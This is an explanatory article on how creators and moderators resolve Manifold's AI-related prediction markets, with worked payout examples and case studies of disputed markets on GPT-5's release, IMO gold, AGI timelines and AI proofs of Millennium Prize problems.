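# How Manifold's AI markets are resolved by their creators, and the disputes that follow

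## Who decides the outcome of a Manifold market

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on the answers to questions about the future. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021. Any user can create a market by writing a question. Other users then buy and sell shares in the possible answers, and the current price serves as a forecast. AI is a popular subject. James Grugett once counted more than 1,000 questions under the topic "AI Safety", out of more than 130,000 on the whole site.

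The person who wrote a Manifold market's question, known as the market's creator, normally decides which answer was right. The creator may also hold shares in the market, and so might gain from one answer.

### Shares, prices and payouts

Traders pay in mana (Ṁ). According to Manifold's FAQ of 18 April 2026, a new account receives Ṁ1,000 free, and users can buy more mana but cannot convert it to cash. When a yes-or-no market resolves, each share of the correct answer pays Ṁ1 and each share of the other answer pays nothing.

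In a hypothetical market on whether a company will release a certain model by June, YES shares trade at Ṁ0.60. A trader who buys 100 of them spends Ṁ60 and will collect either Ṁ100 or nothing, so she expects to break even if she thinks the probability of YES is 60%. If she thinks it is 70%, she expects to gain Ṁ10, and buys. A trader who thinks it is 50% does better with NO shares at Ṁ0.40, since 100 of them cost Ṁ40 and are worth Ṁ50 to him. Buying YES raises the price of YES and buying NO lowers it, so the price drifts towards a level at which traders with mana to spend think neither side is underpriced. That is why people read Ṁ0.60 as a 60% forecast. Strictly, it is a forecast that the creator will resolve the market to YES, since the creator's resolution determines which shares pay out.

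If no other trader has a matching offer open, the trade is with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and moves it with every purchase. The 100 shares would then cost a little more than Ṁ60, because the price climbs as she buys. The program draws on a pool of mana called the market's liquidity. The creator's fee for opening the market starts the pool, and anyone can add to it. The larger the pool, the more mana it takes to move the price.

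Closing a market is separate from resolving it. When a market closes, trading stops, and traders' mana stays where it is until the creator extends the closing date or picks an outcome. Besides YES and NO, the creator can choose a percentage. At 75%, each YES share pays Ṁ0.75 and each NO share pays Ṁ0.25.

### Why the founders left the decision to creators

In the post announcing the site's launch, James Grugett called the idea a "crazy new twist on prediction markets". His example was a market on whether a date will go well, judged by the person who went on it. He acknowledged that a creator can be dishonest, or a trader may just disagree with the resolution, "with no recourse".

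In return, Grugett hoped to get a much wider range of questions. On older sites, a small staff chose the questions and kept to those with an objective test, which he likened to a drunk searching under the streetlight because the light is good there. No outside source can answer "Will I enjoy moving to Miami?"; only the person asking can. He also argued that a single judge makes resolution far simpler even for objective questions, because no committee has to meet and the creator can pay out as soon as the news is in.

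AI questions include both kinds. Whether a company released a model by a given date is close to a matter of record. Whether a system amounts to AGI (artificial general intelligence) is more like the Miami example, because no agreed body certifies AGI and much depends on what the creator meant by the term.

Grugett later recalled that nearly everyone the founders told about the plan, including partners at the start-up investor Y Combinator, thought it crazy to let a person create a market, trade in it and then resolve it by their own judgment. The exception was Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and gave them a grant. After the site launched, Grugett conceded that some creators are careless or act in bad faith, but held that the system "largely works". A trader who dislikes how somebody resolves questions can stop betting in that person's markets: "Vote with your feet."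 This protects the trader's future bets but doesn't recover mana already lost. It helps even less when a creator's one important market takes ten years to resolve, because traders may have little record to judge the creator by until it is too late.

### From no enforcement to limited intervention

At first, Manifold left it to traders to avoid creators they did not trust. Manifold's *Community FAQ*, which the user Isaac King compiled and whose text dates from about mid-2022, answers "Nothing" to the question of what happens if a creator resolves a market incorrectly or never resolves it. The site was meant to have the freedom of a Twitter poll. Staff might email the creator of a large market who had forgotten about it. Creators could bet in their own markets, and if they did so in a "shady" way, such as putting everything on the right answer just before closing, the only penalty was that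 other people might stay away.

In a later FAQ, from when new accounts began with Ṁ500, Manifold left itself slightly more room to intervene. It wrote that it would generally not step in "outside of exceptional circumstances", and that a resolution was irreversible. It also tried not to punish creators for resolving to N/A, which cancels a market.

Resolving a market N/A reverses every trade in it, which often hurts traders. Suppose Ana buys 100 YES shares for Ṁ40 and sells them for Ṁ70 after the price rises. If the market then resolves N/A, Manifold takes back her Ṁ30 profit, which can push her balance below zero if she has already spent it in other markets. Traders who still hold shares get back what they paid for them. Those who supplied liquidity also get their mana back, including the creator's original fee.

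Daniel Reeves, a Manifold user, argues against resolving markets as N/A in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, a poll with an essay attached (copy of February 2025). One of his worries is cheating. For example, a creator could open a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bet everything on YES. If aliens come, the creator wins. If they don't, the creator can question whether "aliens" had to mean extraterrestrials, let the argument run, and then offer N/A as the fair way out, which avoids a loss on the bet.

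Reeves's rule of thumb is that N/A may be the least unfair outcome if the ambiguity was no likelier to come up under one answer than under another. A little arithmetic bears him out. Suppose YES has a true probability of 20% and always resolves YES when it happens, while half of all NO outcomes end in N/A. Out of 100 such markets, 20 pay YES, 40 pay NO and 40 refund everybody. Only the 60 that pay out affect a trader's profit, so the break-even price of a YES share is 20/60, about 33%, for an event with a 20% chance. In general, let a be the chance of N/A if the true answer is YES, and b the chance if it is NO. The break-even price is then

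p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)],

which, for any p between 0 and 1, equals p only when a and b are the same. A creator who can cancel at will is therefore a problem for the forecast as well as for the losers.

Manifold's decision in the spring of 2024 to add cash prizes finally led it to restrict creators' use of N/A. Stephen Grugett told users in Manifold's *Why pivot* that the site "isn't working as a business": it had sold about $130,000 worth of mana in total and was on track to pay out more than $500,000 in charitable donations, most of it from a grant. With cash prizes, mana became something the company owed. Clawing back play money is a nuisance, but once traders can withdraw their winnings, there may be nothing left to claw back. Manifold announced in May that creators would no longer be able to resolve to N/A in the typical case, citing the abuse that follows when traders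 cash out profits that an N/A later cancels.

Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024), also attributed the tighter rules to the arrival of real money. He reported that Austin Chen was leaving the site, though not explicitly because of the pivot. The new rule caused problems for honest creators, many of whom had written conditional questions (if this happens, will that follow?) and promised to resolve them N/A if the condition failed. Manifold suggested using a multiple-choice market instead, with each combination of the two events as a separate answer.

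The prize scheme had ended by May 2026, when the creator of *What will be true of Manifold's next Pivot?*, a market about the site's next change of direction, listed "Adding back sweepstakes" among the possibilities. The restriction on N/A remains, even though the reason for it is gone. In its April 2026 FAQ, Manifold reserves N/A for moderators and staff and warns creators not to design markets that rely on it. Creators still resolve their markets and are still "free to use their judgment". But Manifold has changed the emphasis of the passage on exceptional circumstances, in which moderators "will overturn resolutions", and has removed the old line about irreversibility. A disputed resolution stands if it follows the rules, but abuse, misresolution or a technical failure can lead to a different one.

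### The moderators' rules, case by case

Manifold gives some users, called moderators, powers over other people's markets. Much of their work is routine maintenance. On Manifund, a charitable funding site that grew out of Manifold, an evaluator named Eliza praised the moderator SirCryptomind for banning spam accounts, resolving closed markets and asking creators to clarify.

Under Manifold's written instructions as of 28 February 2026, moderators are to balance the autonomy of creators, many of whom feel they own their markets, against quick resolution and clear criteria. In practice, autonomy gets a lot of the weight.

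If a market's outcome is obvious and its creator is inactive, a moderator may resolve it straight away. Manifold counts creators as active if they have placed a bet, written a comment or made a market in the past two weeks. If the creator is active, the moderator posts a comment and waits a day, except on markets by staff and a few named users. Traders receive what the creator should have paid them, Ṁ1 for each winning share. Users also tell one another to wait for the creator. When a trader in AmmonLam's market on the 2025 Nobel prizes called for the creator and the moderators in the same comment, another user, ian, replied that the creator should have time to respond first.

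If the answer is still unclear after a market's closing date, the moderator can reopen the market or ask an active creator to do it. If something has happened that might satisfy the criteria but people read the criteria differently, the moderator should first try to get a decision from the creator. A wait of a couple of months is acceptable because Manifold lends traders mana against their open positions, so a delay ties up less of it. If the creator doesn't decide, three moderators consider the question, about a week after the close if the creator is inactive. If all three agree that the case leans far enough towards one reading, the market pays out on that reading. Otherwise, it resolves N/A, and every trader's mana goes back to where it started.

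Because the three moderators must be unanimous, a trader on the losing side of an abandoned market can get an N/A by persuading just one of them that the matter is doubtful. In the discussion under Reeves's essay on Manifold, the user Joshua Wilkes described traders who spot an ambiguity, keep quiet about it, bet on whichever side pays more, and plan to demand N/A if the ruling goes against them. Reeves would rather have a panel resolve such markets to a percentage, its best estimate of the chance that the missing creator would have said YES. In the same thread, Eliza was unsure whether moderators should guess what the creator would have thought or give their own view when a question depends on the creator's opinion. This could affect the outcome of a market on AGI, since people who had bet on the creator's idea of AGI might find the moderators applying their own.

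Suppose a creator resolves a market on a December model release to NO on December 20, with eleven days left in the month. If NO is at least 90% likely to be right, a moderator does not force the market open, but asks the creator to undo the resolution and set a new closing date. If the creator refuses, the NO holders keep their payout. If the model then comes out on December 28, a moderator can re-resolve the market to YES, and the payout passes to the YES holders.

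If a creator blatantly misresolves a market, a moderator may correct the outcome, so that each correct share pays Ṁ1, and warn the creator. Everyone must agree that the resolution is wrong under the market's criteria. A creator who made an honest mistake can also ask for the correction.

If a market's criteria leave room for interpretation and the creator's reading can be defended, "even if poorly", moderators may comment and make suggestions but may not change the outcome. The losing traders get nothing back. This is probably the rule that matters most for AI markets, because both sides usually have some argument in a dispute over whether a model "counts" as released or a proof is an AI's own. In its guidance on running a market (copy of 2 January 2026), Manifold instead sets expectations for creators. They should clarify criteria that prove vague or that events have overtaken, and they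 should not exploit loopholes and technicalities in their own markets, though traders may.

A creator who profits from an ambiguous resolution gets the benefit of the doubt and a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. The resolution stands and the creator keeps the profit. After obvious fraud or a repeat offence, the moderator resolves the market correctly if it has a correct answer, or as N/A if the criteria are truly ambiguous. An N/A resolution takes away the creator's gain, but also the profits of honest traders who had sold earlier. The moderator then reports the creator to Manifold's administrators, who may impose a fine or a ban.

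Manifold listed several kinds of ban in its guide to moderators' powers (copy of 17 January 2026). A ban on market control stops a user from creating, editing or resolving markets. A trading ban stops bets and transfers of mana, and a posting ban stops comments and messages. Each ban can vary in length, and moderators are supposed to treat repeat offenders more harshly.

There is no sign that these rules changed during 2026. In the February 2025 copy, Eliza had already described the requirement that three moderators agree unanimously as current policy, and it was still in force a year later. The April 2026 FAQ is consistent with the moderators' instructions on who may overturn a resolution and who may use N/A. The most visible event of the year was the launch of Manifold's spin-off MNX, a separate real-money exchange for AI-related contracts. In February, the creator of the market on Manifold's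 next pivot ruled that MNX did not count as one because it had not changed how he used Manifold itself.

### Markets that can never resolve

All of this assumes somebody will be around to resolve the market. In its guidance for creators, Manifold uses "Will all humans die by AI" as its example of a question that can never resolve. If the answer were YES, nobody would be left to resolve the market or collect the winnings.

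Users can still ask such questions, but moderators or administrators may make the market unranked, so that profits from it no longer count towards the site's leagues. The market may also lose its subsidies. Ordinarily, for each of the first 50 traders, the creator earns Ṁ5 and Manifold adds Ṁ20 to the liquidity pool, with smaller amounts for each trader after that. Manifold does not take back bonuses already paid, and it may keep subsidising a market that seems valuable.

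Manifold also lends mana only against positions in ranked markets. In an unranked market, a trader who thinks the price of AI extinction is too high can buy NO, but may have to leave the mana there for years without a loan or league credit. If the market has also lost its subsidy, its pool is smaller, and someone else needs less mana to push the price back up.

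## How the criteria of AI markets change after trading begins

Traders often bet on a market before they notice a gap in its criteria. Creators usually address the gap with a clarification that explains how they will interpret the criteria.

### From a comment to the description

Traders ask questions in the comments under a market, and the creator answers there. A program on the site also scans creators' comments. When it classifies a comment as a ruling on the criteria, it adds a short version to the end of the market's description, with the date and the label "AI summary of creator comment". Traders can then see the new rule without opening the comments.

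Manifold had introduced these summaries by 4 February 2025, when the program condensed a comment by Lovre, the creator of the market *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025). Lovre had written that he meant to exclude AlphaProof, a mathematics system from Google DeepMind, "which AFAIK is just an internal Google thing?" The summary kept much the same rule, excluding "internal tools like Alphaproof", but omitted his doubt about whether AlphaProof was internal. If outsiders had been able to use AlphaProof, the summary could have misled a trader who relied on it.

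The program also has to select which comments become updates. In the same month, the user FranklinBaldo, who described the tool as "relatively new", opened Manifold's *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update* (2025). Two of his answers became updates, and he resolved the market at 50%. The other answers mostly explained how a percentage resolution pays out, so traders who read only the description missed little.

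Creators can edit their own descriptions, so a creator who notices that the program has written a poor summary should be able to correct it. Until then, people may rely on the program's wording when they bet.

### Launches and release dates

In June 2025 the user manipool opened Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025). Under the original wording, the market would resolve YES if OpenAI "officially releases GPT-5 on or before July 31, 2025". A trader, yetforever, asked what would happen if OpenAI announced the model by the end of July but had not begun to roll it out. The creator replied that the public had to be able to use the product. On 11 July the program added this to the description and stated explicitly what manipool had only implied, that an announcement alone would not be enough.

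Eight days later an OpenAI researcher wrote that the company was "releasing GPT-5 soon", in a post reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). After the clarification, YES holders could hardly argue that a statement like this counted as a launch. The market resolved NO on 2 August. The clarification favoured NO holders, though the most successful trader made only Ṁ191. It also left a second ambiguity, because the title used "before July 31" and the criteria used "on or before", so a release on 31 July would have started another argument.

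An invented example shows how such an answer can change the value of traders' shares. A trader thinks there is a 40% chance that the public will be able to use a new model by the deadline, and a further 20% chance that its maker will only have announced it by then. She is 75% confident that the creator will accept an announcement, so she values 100 YES shares at 40 + 0.75 × 20 = Ṁ55 and buys them at that price. If the creator then rules out announcements, her shares are worth Ṁ40, and she has lost Ṁ15 in expected value without any news about the model. A trader who paid Ṁ45 for 100 NO shares has gained Ṁ15, since those are now worth Ṁ60.

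Bayesian (2025) defined "release" more carefully in *On what DAY will Gemini 3 be released?*. The release date would be the first day on which some members of the general public could use Google's model through an official Google website or the Gemini API, the service that connects other software to it. Private testing did not count. But Bayesian had not named a time zone, and the release date could depend on it. For example, a launch at 10 p.m. on a Monday in California would fall on Tuesday in New York.

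When the user Quroe asked about this, Bayesian answered that the market would resolve N/A if Eastern and Pacific time gave different dates. The program added the rule to the description on 31 October 2025. Another trader asked why Bayesian would not split the payout between the two days. Bayesian replied "idk I felt like it" and added that there was no chance of it mattering.

The choice favours some traders over others. Suppose Ana paid Ṁ8 for 100 shares in Tuesday and Ben paid Ṁ8 for 100 shares in Friday, and Google launches late on Monday evening, California time. Under a split, Ana collects Ṁ50 and Ben gets nothing. Under N/A, each gets Ṁ8 back. Bayesian's rule therefore helps traders who picked a wrong day at the expense of those who picked one of the two right ones. Bayesian would also have needed a moderator or staff member to apply it. However, the rule could affect payouts only if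 the launch fell within a three-hour window each night. Quroe opened a side market on whether the main one would end in N/A, and someone was soon advertising YES shares there at four cents each.

### A tie at the top of a ranking

The user strutheo borrowed the rules for Manifold's *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?* from Kalshi, a real-money exchange, rather than writing a full set. The market was to have "the exact same result" as Kalshi's equivalent, which relied on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models.

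Kalshi's rules did not fit strutheo's market. Kalshi asked a separate yes-or-no question about each company, so it could resolve all of them NO, and under its 2024 rules it did so for any companies that tied for first place. In strutheo's market the companies were competing answers to a single question, so at least one answer had to receive the payout. A tie was a realistic possibility, as Kalshi had issued a clarification of its own in March 2024, when two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 shared first place with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus.

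A trader asked whether a tie would go to the answer "Other". At first strutheo offered to resolve the tied companies at 50% each "or use kalshis ruling". The trader pointed out that the two differed, and strutheo settled on 50% each. A trader with 100 shares in one of two tied companies would then collect Ṁ50, whereas Kalshi's rule would have paid nothing. Anyone who had bought "Other" hoping for a tie could no longer win that way.

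The exception for ties is now near the top of the description, directly after the promise to match Kalshi. It has no date, so a newcomer would take it for part of the original bet, although strutheo probably added it after this exchange.

### The Math Olympiad market

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest in which school students solve six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both research the risks of advanced AI. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Manifold's co-founder Austin Chen turned this into a market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, which would resolve YES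 if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had described slightly different feats. Christiano required the AI to exist before the contest, while Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". The difference matters because solutions appear online almost as soon as the contest is over, and a model trained later may have them in its training data. When traders on Manifold raised this, Chen replied that the deadline was still the end of 2025 unless Yudkowsky said otherwise. If the two men disagreed, a yes from either would be enough for the market to resolve YES.

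A sharper dispute began around January 2025, when AdamK wanted somebody to test o3-mini, a new OpenAI model, on the 2024 problems. He argued on Manifold that a gold-level score should count if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never been exposed to the problems, since the bet covered several years' contests. Eric Neyman answered that the AI had to be built before the contest it was tested on, which ruled out o3-mini for 2024. He bought Ṁ10,000 of NO along with one of his replies. Christiano then wrote in the thread, "At this point I'd judge based only on the 2025 IMO," and he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

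This helped the NO side, at least temporarily, by removing a way for the market to resolve YES quickly. AdamK had said he would lose little by waiting because of Manifold's loans.

Christiano's answer was on the page by 31 January 2025, but it was never added to the description because the program summarises only creators' comments and he was not the market's creator. In a copy of the page from 12 July, the last update to the criteria was still Chen's from July 2024, when he changed "by 2025" in the title to "by the end of 2025".

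Traders kept questioning the criteria. A copy of the market page from April 2025 includes a complaint from pietrokc that the outcome would depend on whether "two random people" thought a test was fair, and that a market needing only one of them to agree was biased towards YES. He preferred a rival market by the user jack, who had excluded the 2024 problems from the start and required a report within a month of the 2025 contest. By May the price had moved away from those of other Olympiad markets, and a trader asked Chen how he would handle an ambiguous verdict. Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the two men to work out how their debate had settled, and hoped they would write it up in enough detail to resolve the market.

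Christiano then posted a long statement of how he would judge, which *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) picked out for its thoroughness. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had solved enough of that year's problems for gold, not counting partial credit. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal one, and could draft many before choosing one to submit. Its makers could not run a hundred separate attempts and report the one that worked. If they gave no running time and the system seemed to need a lot of computing, he would assume it had broken the time limit. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

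He also estimated how much the wording mattered. Allowing attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year would have raised his original 8% to about 10%. Letting an AI try any past Olympiad at any time would have had "a much much higher probability", but was obviously not what the two men had meant. Christiano thought the market would probably resolve YES anyway if Yudkowsky claimed victory based on a late-2025 attempt.

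In the copy of 12 July, the price was 45%, with about 2,900 traders. A week later OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems within the time limit, scoring 35 points out of 42, the threshold for gold. Three former medallists had graded the proofs for the company. Two days later Google announced the same score, graded by the Olympiad's own coordinators. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the mathematician Terence Tao, who declined to comment on self-reported results whose methods had not been public in advance. Tao argued that a team can look much better if it picks its best solutions or quietly withdraws after a failure. Christiano had addressed self-grading and repeated attempts before anyone knew the result, so it was hard to dismiss his rules as an excuse for either side.

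The price jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, according to a comment under Christiano's post. The market resolved YES, "with Paul confirming", according to a later comment. Traders who had paid around Ṁ40 for 100 YES shares just before the announcement collected Ṁ100, and NO holders got nothing.

The market also had a parallel version with cash prizes, which Manifold cancelled on 9 December 2024, seven months before the contest. Saved copies of the page that read "N/A" and "resolved Dec 9" refer to that version. When asked why it had closed, Manifold replied that the "resolution criteria are not really good enough for a sweepstakes market". The mana version kept the same criteria and stayed open.

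### Is a clarification fair to people who have already bet?

The invented example shows why Manifold's advice to clarify vague criteria can be fair. The trader's shares would have been worth Ṁ60, instead of Ṁ40, if the creator had accepted announcements. She paid Ṁ55 because she gave the higher value a 75% chance and the lower a 25% chance, so her price already reflected the doubt that the creator's reply removed. If the creator hadn't replied, she would have had to guess until the resolution, when she could no longer sell. She would then have had little recourse, as long as the creator's reading was defensible.

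A trader has a stronger case that a clarification rewrites the bet when she had no reason to think the criteria were unclear. If the criteria had plainly allowed announcements, she would have bought shares worth Ṁ60 and held shares worth Ṁ40 after the clarification. Eliza wrote in a discussion of AI-written descriptions that creators surprisingly often make "corrections" in the comments that dramatically change a market's probability. Creators who trade also have an advantage, because they know what a clarification will be before they post it and can buy the side it favours.

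It matters a lot when a creator answers a question about the criteria. The answer is hard to slant while nobody knows which reading will win, but once a company has announced a model without releasing it, the same answer determines which side gets the mana.

### Descriptions written by AI

Some gaps exist from the start because the creator did not write the criteria. Manifold has a button that generates a description from the question. The GPT-5 market's description was probably generated this way, because it has the usual headings of such text ("Resolution criteria", "Background" and "Considerations"). It has a long passage on OpenAI's past delays and only one sentence on what would count as a release.

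Manifold labels its AI summaries of comments, but not the market descriptions that its AI button generates. The Manifold poll *Should LLM generated market description text be clearly labeled?* offered the choices "Yes" and "It's fine how it is", and about 30 users voted. As a sample, the poll's creator pasted in the description that the button had generated for the poll itself. It began with a stray line about searching for relevant information, then discussed disclosure laws in Europe, China and several American states.

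The users who commented all favoured labelling AI-written text. ImaPerson wanted a label on any message that a reader might take for a person's own words. Another user thought that unedited chatbot output clearly needed a label, but found the boundary difficult because people may edit a draft heavily, or discuss a question with a chatbot and then write the text themselves. Eliza said a label would help traders tell whether the creator had thought about the market "for more than 5 seconds", and advised them not to bet if the creator hadn't.

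## Disputed resolutions of AI markets

### RemNi's AGI markets

In 2023 a Manifold user called RemNi began a series of markets on whether AGI would arrive before a given year, with deadlines that run to 2048. The markets all share one description. *Will we get AGI before 2026?* (copy of 1 November 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "understand, learn, and apply its intelligence" to a wide variety of problems, much as a human can. In theory it can do any intellectual task that a person can, and it can learn quickly and from experience. The market resolves YES if someone creates and publicly announces such a system before the deadline.

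The description of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* sounds demanding but contains no test for AGI. When a trader asked how RemNi would track progress, RemNi replied that no list of criteria had seemed right yet and that they planned to stay close to the general consensus on what AGI means. A label on the comment shows that RemNi held NO shares. RemNi promised to find or write a list but never added one to the description.

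In mid-March 2025 Daniel Reeves, a Manifold moderator and critic of N/A resolutions, told traders that RemNi had deleted the account. He asked what they thought of making the whole series copy Manifold's own "AGI When?" market, which relied on a strict Turing test. In such a test, judges hold long text conversations with an AI and with real people, and the AI passes if they can't reliably tell which is which.

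Most of the traders who answered disliked the idea. One had bet heavily in the series because its description did not rely on a Turing test, and expected a YES resolution only when AGI was obvious to ordinary people. Another thought that judges who knew the weaknesses of current models would fill the test with trick questions that many of the human participants would also fail. A third pointed out that AI companies train their models not to deceive people, so models might pass a test of deception a year or two late. VitorBosshard asked why anyone should change the criteria just because the creator had left. Reeves answered that he only wanted to clarify phrases such as "learns quickly".

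The main alternative, which several traders preferred, was the "drop-in remote worker", a term from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essays *Situational Awareness* for an AI that an employer could use in place of a remote worker. Dulaman objected that this was still weaker than RemNi's description, which requires an AI to learn quickly and from experience. An AI might replace a programmer on one company's code without being able to do either. DavidHiggs replied that an AI able to do most remote jobs would very likely need to keep learning. Dulaman agreed that the share of remote jobs was a better measure, but worried that it would partly reflect how fast companies adopt AI.

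Reeves also disclosed that he was "betting heavily on NO" in RemNi's markets for the next few years. He expected the remote-worker definition to be harder to satisfy than the Turing test, so choosing it would help his bets. He wrote that his "ironic bias" was to choose the Turing test so that nobody could accuse him of favouring himself. That would not have been neutral either, since it would have hurt NO holders who had bet on a stricter standard. He left the question open and asked for more comments.

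### One moderator's market decides another's

On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, added a rule making *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* the baseline for RemNi's series of markets. If the baseline market resolves NO for the year in question and every earlier year, RemNi's market also resolves NO. If it resolves YES, "we dig into the nitty gritty", and RemNi's market could still resolve NO. For that closer look, Stralor pointed traders to a comment under the 2026 market.

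The rule partly addresses Dulaman's objection. If every AI that fits RemNi's description could also serve as a drop-in remote worker, then there is no AGI in a year without drop-in workers. If drop-in workers did arrive, people could still argue about learning.

But an AI could meet one definition without meeting the other. Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?* (copy of 30 October 2025) excludes an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a human worker, while RemNi's description doesn't mention speed or cost. Suppose a company announces in December 2027 a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, but more slowly and at ten times a person's wage. "Before 2028" would seem to be a YES under RemNi's description, but it would be a NO under Stralor's rule.

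The baseline market also belongs to Reeves. Three days before Stralor's edit, its definition was still "a work in progress", and the market carried a warning in capitals not to trade yet. Forty people had traded about Ṁ7,200 in it, compared with 341 people and Ṁ290,000 in RemNi's 2026 market. The definition had already changed since an earlier version, Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?*, in which an AI had to pass a long Turing test to count. A trader called Primer objected that an honest AI would not pretend to be human, and Reeves dropped the requirement after further complaints.

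Manifold's program for summarising comments made the market's definition of AGI look more settled than it was. In April 2025 Reeves wrote that a Google DeepMind paper "does a good job defining AGI" and that the market still needed a choice among the paper's thresholds. The program's summary was that the definition "will be based on" the paper. Reeves had put a notice above the program's summaries telling readers not to believe them, because he would add the real clarifications himself.

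RemNi's 2026 market almost certainly resolved NO. It stood at 1.1% on 1 November 2025. If AGI had arrived that year, the 2027 market would have had to resolve YES too, yet it was at 3% on Manifold on 9 May 2026, down from 18% on 17 May 2025. One trader, asked about an earlier fall in the price, guessed that people had realised moderators would now decide and would be "predictably more conservative". Dulaman attributed the fall to fading excitement about OpenAI's o3 model.

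How moderators treat a YES matters more for the later deadlines. Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* was at 15% on 9 May 2026, and *Will we get AGI before 2029?* was at 29% on 18 April. Both include Stralor's edit. If a trader thinks Reeves's market has a 40% chance of resolving to a year before 2029, and that moderators would then accept AGI 70% of the time, 100 YES shares in the 2029 market should be worth Ṁ28 to that trader.

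In the comments on the 2027 market, somebody posted a *Nature* article from February 2026 arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. An account run by three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 said there that it was not AGI because it had no persistent learning and had to rebuild its working memory from notes. RemNi's old standard of general consensus would be hard to apply if experts were split.

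### The statement on extinction risk

In May 2023 traders worried about a creator who was still active. On 20 May a new user, Quinesweeper, opened three markets on whether there would be another "well-recognized" letter or statement on AI risk by the end of May, June or July. Traders quickly pushed the May market from 50% to 10%. The next day Quinesweeper began buying YES, as a well-known trader called firstuserhere was already doing.

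Quinesweeper had no track record as a market creator, and the term "well-recognized" left him some discretion over how to resolve the market. Some traders feared that he was buying a lot of YES shares and would resolve the market YES regardless of what happened. Manifold's staff promised to correct the resolution if he did.

The promise affected what a NO share was worth. Suppose a trader gave a real statement a 10% chance, and thought that if none appeared there was a 30% chance that Quinesweeper would cheat. Without the promise, 100 NO shares were worth 100 × 0.9 × 0.7 = Ṁ63 to her. If she trusted the staff to reverse a false YES, they were worth Ṁ90, and she could bet on whether a statement would appear without judging the creator's honesty.

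But Quinesweeper had inside information that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signatories would include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market because it feared a leak before its press material was ready. He sold his YES shares and asked Manifold whether it could delete the market. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect information. Quinesweeper took the market off the public listings and hid some of the comments, which made traders more curious.

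Other people who had seen the statement or heard about it kept buying. A few agreed not to buy above 55%, to avoid revealing what they knew. The trader jack was 95% sure that somebody had inside information but unsure about the date. On 29 May he put the chance of publication that month at 55%, and he held NO in the May market and YES in the June and July markets. The Center published the statement on 30 May, and the May market resolved YES.

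The fraud that traders feared did not happen, so the staff had no resolution to correct. The traders were right to suspect the creator's purchases but wrong about the reason for them. NO holders lost to people who knew the answer, and a promise to resolve the market correctly did not protect them from that.

### When AI solved the prize problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of seven problems it chose in 2000. Only one had been solved before September 2026. Manifold's users had opened markets on whether AI would solve another, with detailed rules about what would count. Within three months, two proofs tested those rules.

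OpenAI announced the first on 8 September. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company put about 10,000 AI agents to work on 28 August, and within 88 hours they proved that the equations sometimes break down. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* describes the case they found, a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step.

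In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean community verified that proof too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Neither result was enough to settle Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, which stood at 31% on 12 July 2025. A YES requires a peer-reviewed paper or a submission that the Clay Institute has officially accepted. *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (AIAIAI.FYI, 6 December 2026) reported that formal verification alone does not meet the prize rules, which also require that mathematicians understand the proof and that it gain broad acceptance. The same rules apply to Navier–Stokes. Although the proofs are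 correct, a YES would be premature under the market's criteria until Clay accepts one of them or a journal publishes one after peer review.

The resolution may still be disputed after publication, because the paper or submission must also demonstrate that an AI generated the proof, and referees normally check whether a proof works, not who thought of each step. The criteria let people design, train and prompt the model, but the AI must produce "the complete logical argument" and people may not add new mathematical insights.

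The Riemann proof looks weak on that last condition. Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. A YES holder could call this prompting, but if Alpöge's guidance included a new idea about how to attack the problem, it is hard to see how the proof could qualify.

The case for autonomy is stronger for OpenAI's agents, though there is a dispute here too. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Alpöge. The two rushed out their own results on crucial parts of the question, and Buckmaster accused OpenAI of intruding on their work, which OpenAI denied. The accusation is about credit among researchers, which nobody on Manifold has to settle, but a NO holder could use it to argue that the proof drew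 on human insights. A YES holder could answer that all mathematics builds on earlier work, and that the clause must mean insights people supplied to the model for this proof.

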